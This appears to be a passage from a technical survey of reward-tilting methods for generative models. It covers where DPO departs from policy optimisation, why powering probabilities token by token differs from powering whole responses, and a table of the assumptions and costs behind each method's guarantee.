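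The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and comparisons that cover what the base model produces. If a response makes up 10% of base outputs but only 1% of each side of the recorded pairs, $C$ is at least 100, and the sufficient number of comparisons grows by the same factor. Like the IPO loss, the DPO loss constrains only the ratios between responses that appear in the data. If the data compare only A with B, a model that gives D 99% of the probability can have the same loss as the correct tilt. Policy optimisation would penalise that model, because it measures divergence from the base on the model's own samples, and here the divergence is about 2.9. DPO has no such check, and the risk is greater when one response wins every comparison, because log-odds have no upper limit.

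The equivalence also fails when the network cannot represent all the tilts. DPO then gives most weight to errors on pairs that are common in its data, while policy optimisation gives most weight to errors on outputs that the current model produces, so the two methods can lead to different models. For diffusion and flow models, the DPO loss is itself approximate. Han and colleagues explain that exact output probabilities require solving a differential equation, which takes too much computation during training, so DiffusionDPO uses a bound based on denoising errors.

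### Paying at training or at each query

The same target can take a lot of computation to sample from but little to imitate. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) study the case where the score is the base model's own log-probability. The tilted distribution is then proportional to $p_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}$.

Applying the same power to each token separately does not give this distribution. Suppose two first tokens are equally likely, and one has a single continuation while the other has two equally likely ones. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives the token with a single continuation a probability of two thirds, but squaring token by token leaves it at one half. An exact sampler therefore needs information about complete continuations, so each answer takes a lot of computation.

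Tomihari and Sato instead draw samples in advance from an approximation to the target and train a model on them by maximum likelihood. On reasoning tasks, the trained model performed as well as or better than the sampler, with much less computation per answer. The benefit still depends on the score. In the four-output example, squaring the base probabilities would raise A's share to 68% and lower the average score from 0.75 to 0.39.

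The table compares the main methods under the conditions of their strongest theorems. "Query" means each request for an answer after training.

| Method | Target | Adjustable strength? | Strongest guarantee | Key assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | $p_\lambda$ | Yes, through $\lambda$ | Best average score at its KL divergence; dominance over the base; concentration on the top set | Accurate score and exact sampling | Query |
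| Best-of-$n$ | Highest-scoring of $n$ base draws | In whole steps of $n$ | Dominance over the base; no output gains more than a factor of $n$ | Score ranks outputs correctly | Query |
| Preference flow | Winners of pairwise comparisons, $2p_0b$ | Only by repetition | Exact transport of losers to winners | Exact flow that starts from losers, though the algorithm starts from base samples | Training |
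| Repeated selection | Base restricted to the top set | Through the number of rounds | Convergence to the target | Fixed, bounded score; exact retraining; top set with positive base probability | Training |
| Guided diffusion | $p_\lambda$ | Yes, through $\lambda$ | Exact tilt | Exact average weight $h_t$ at every step | Query, or training if fine-tuned |
| Policy optimisation | $p_\lambda$, or the closest available model in KL(model, target) | Yes, through $\beta$ | Logarithmic regret in $J$ | True score among the candidates; exact fitting and sampling | Training |
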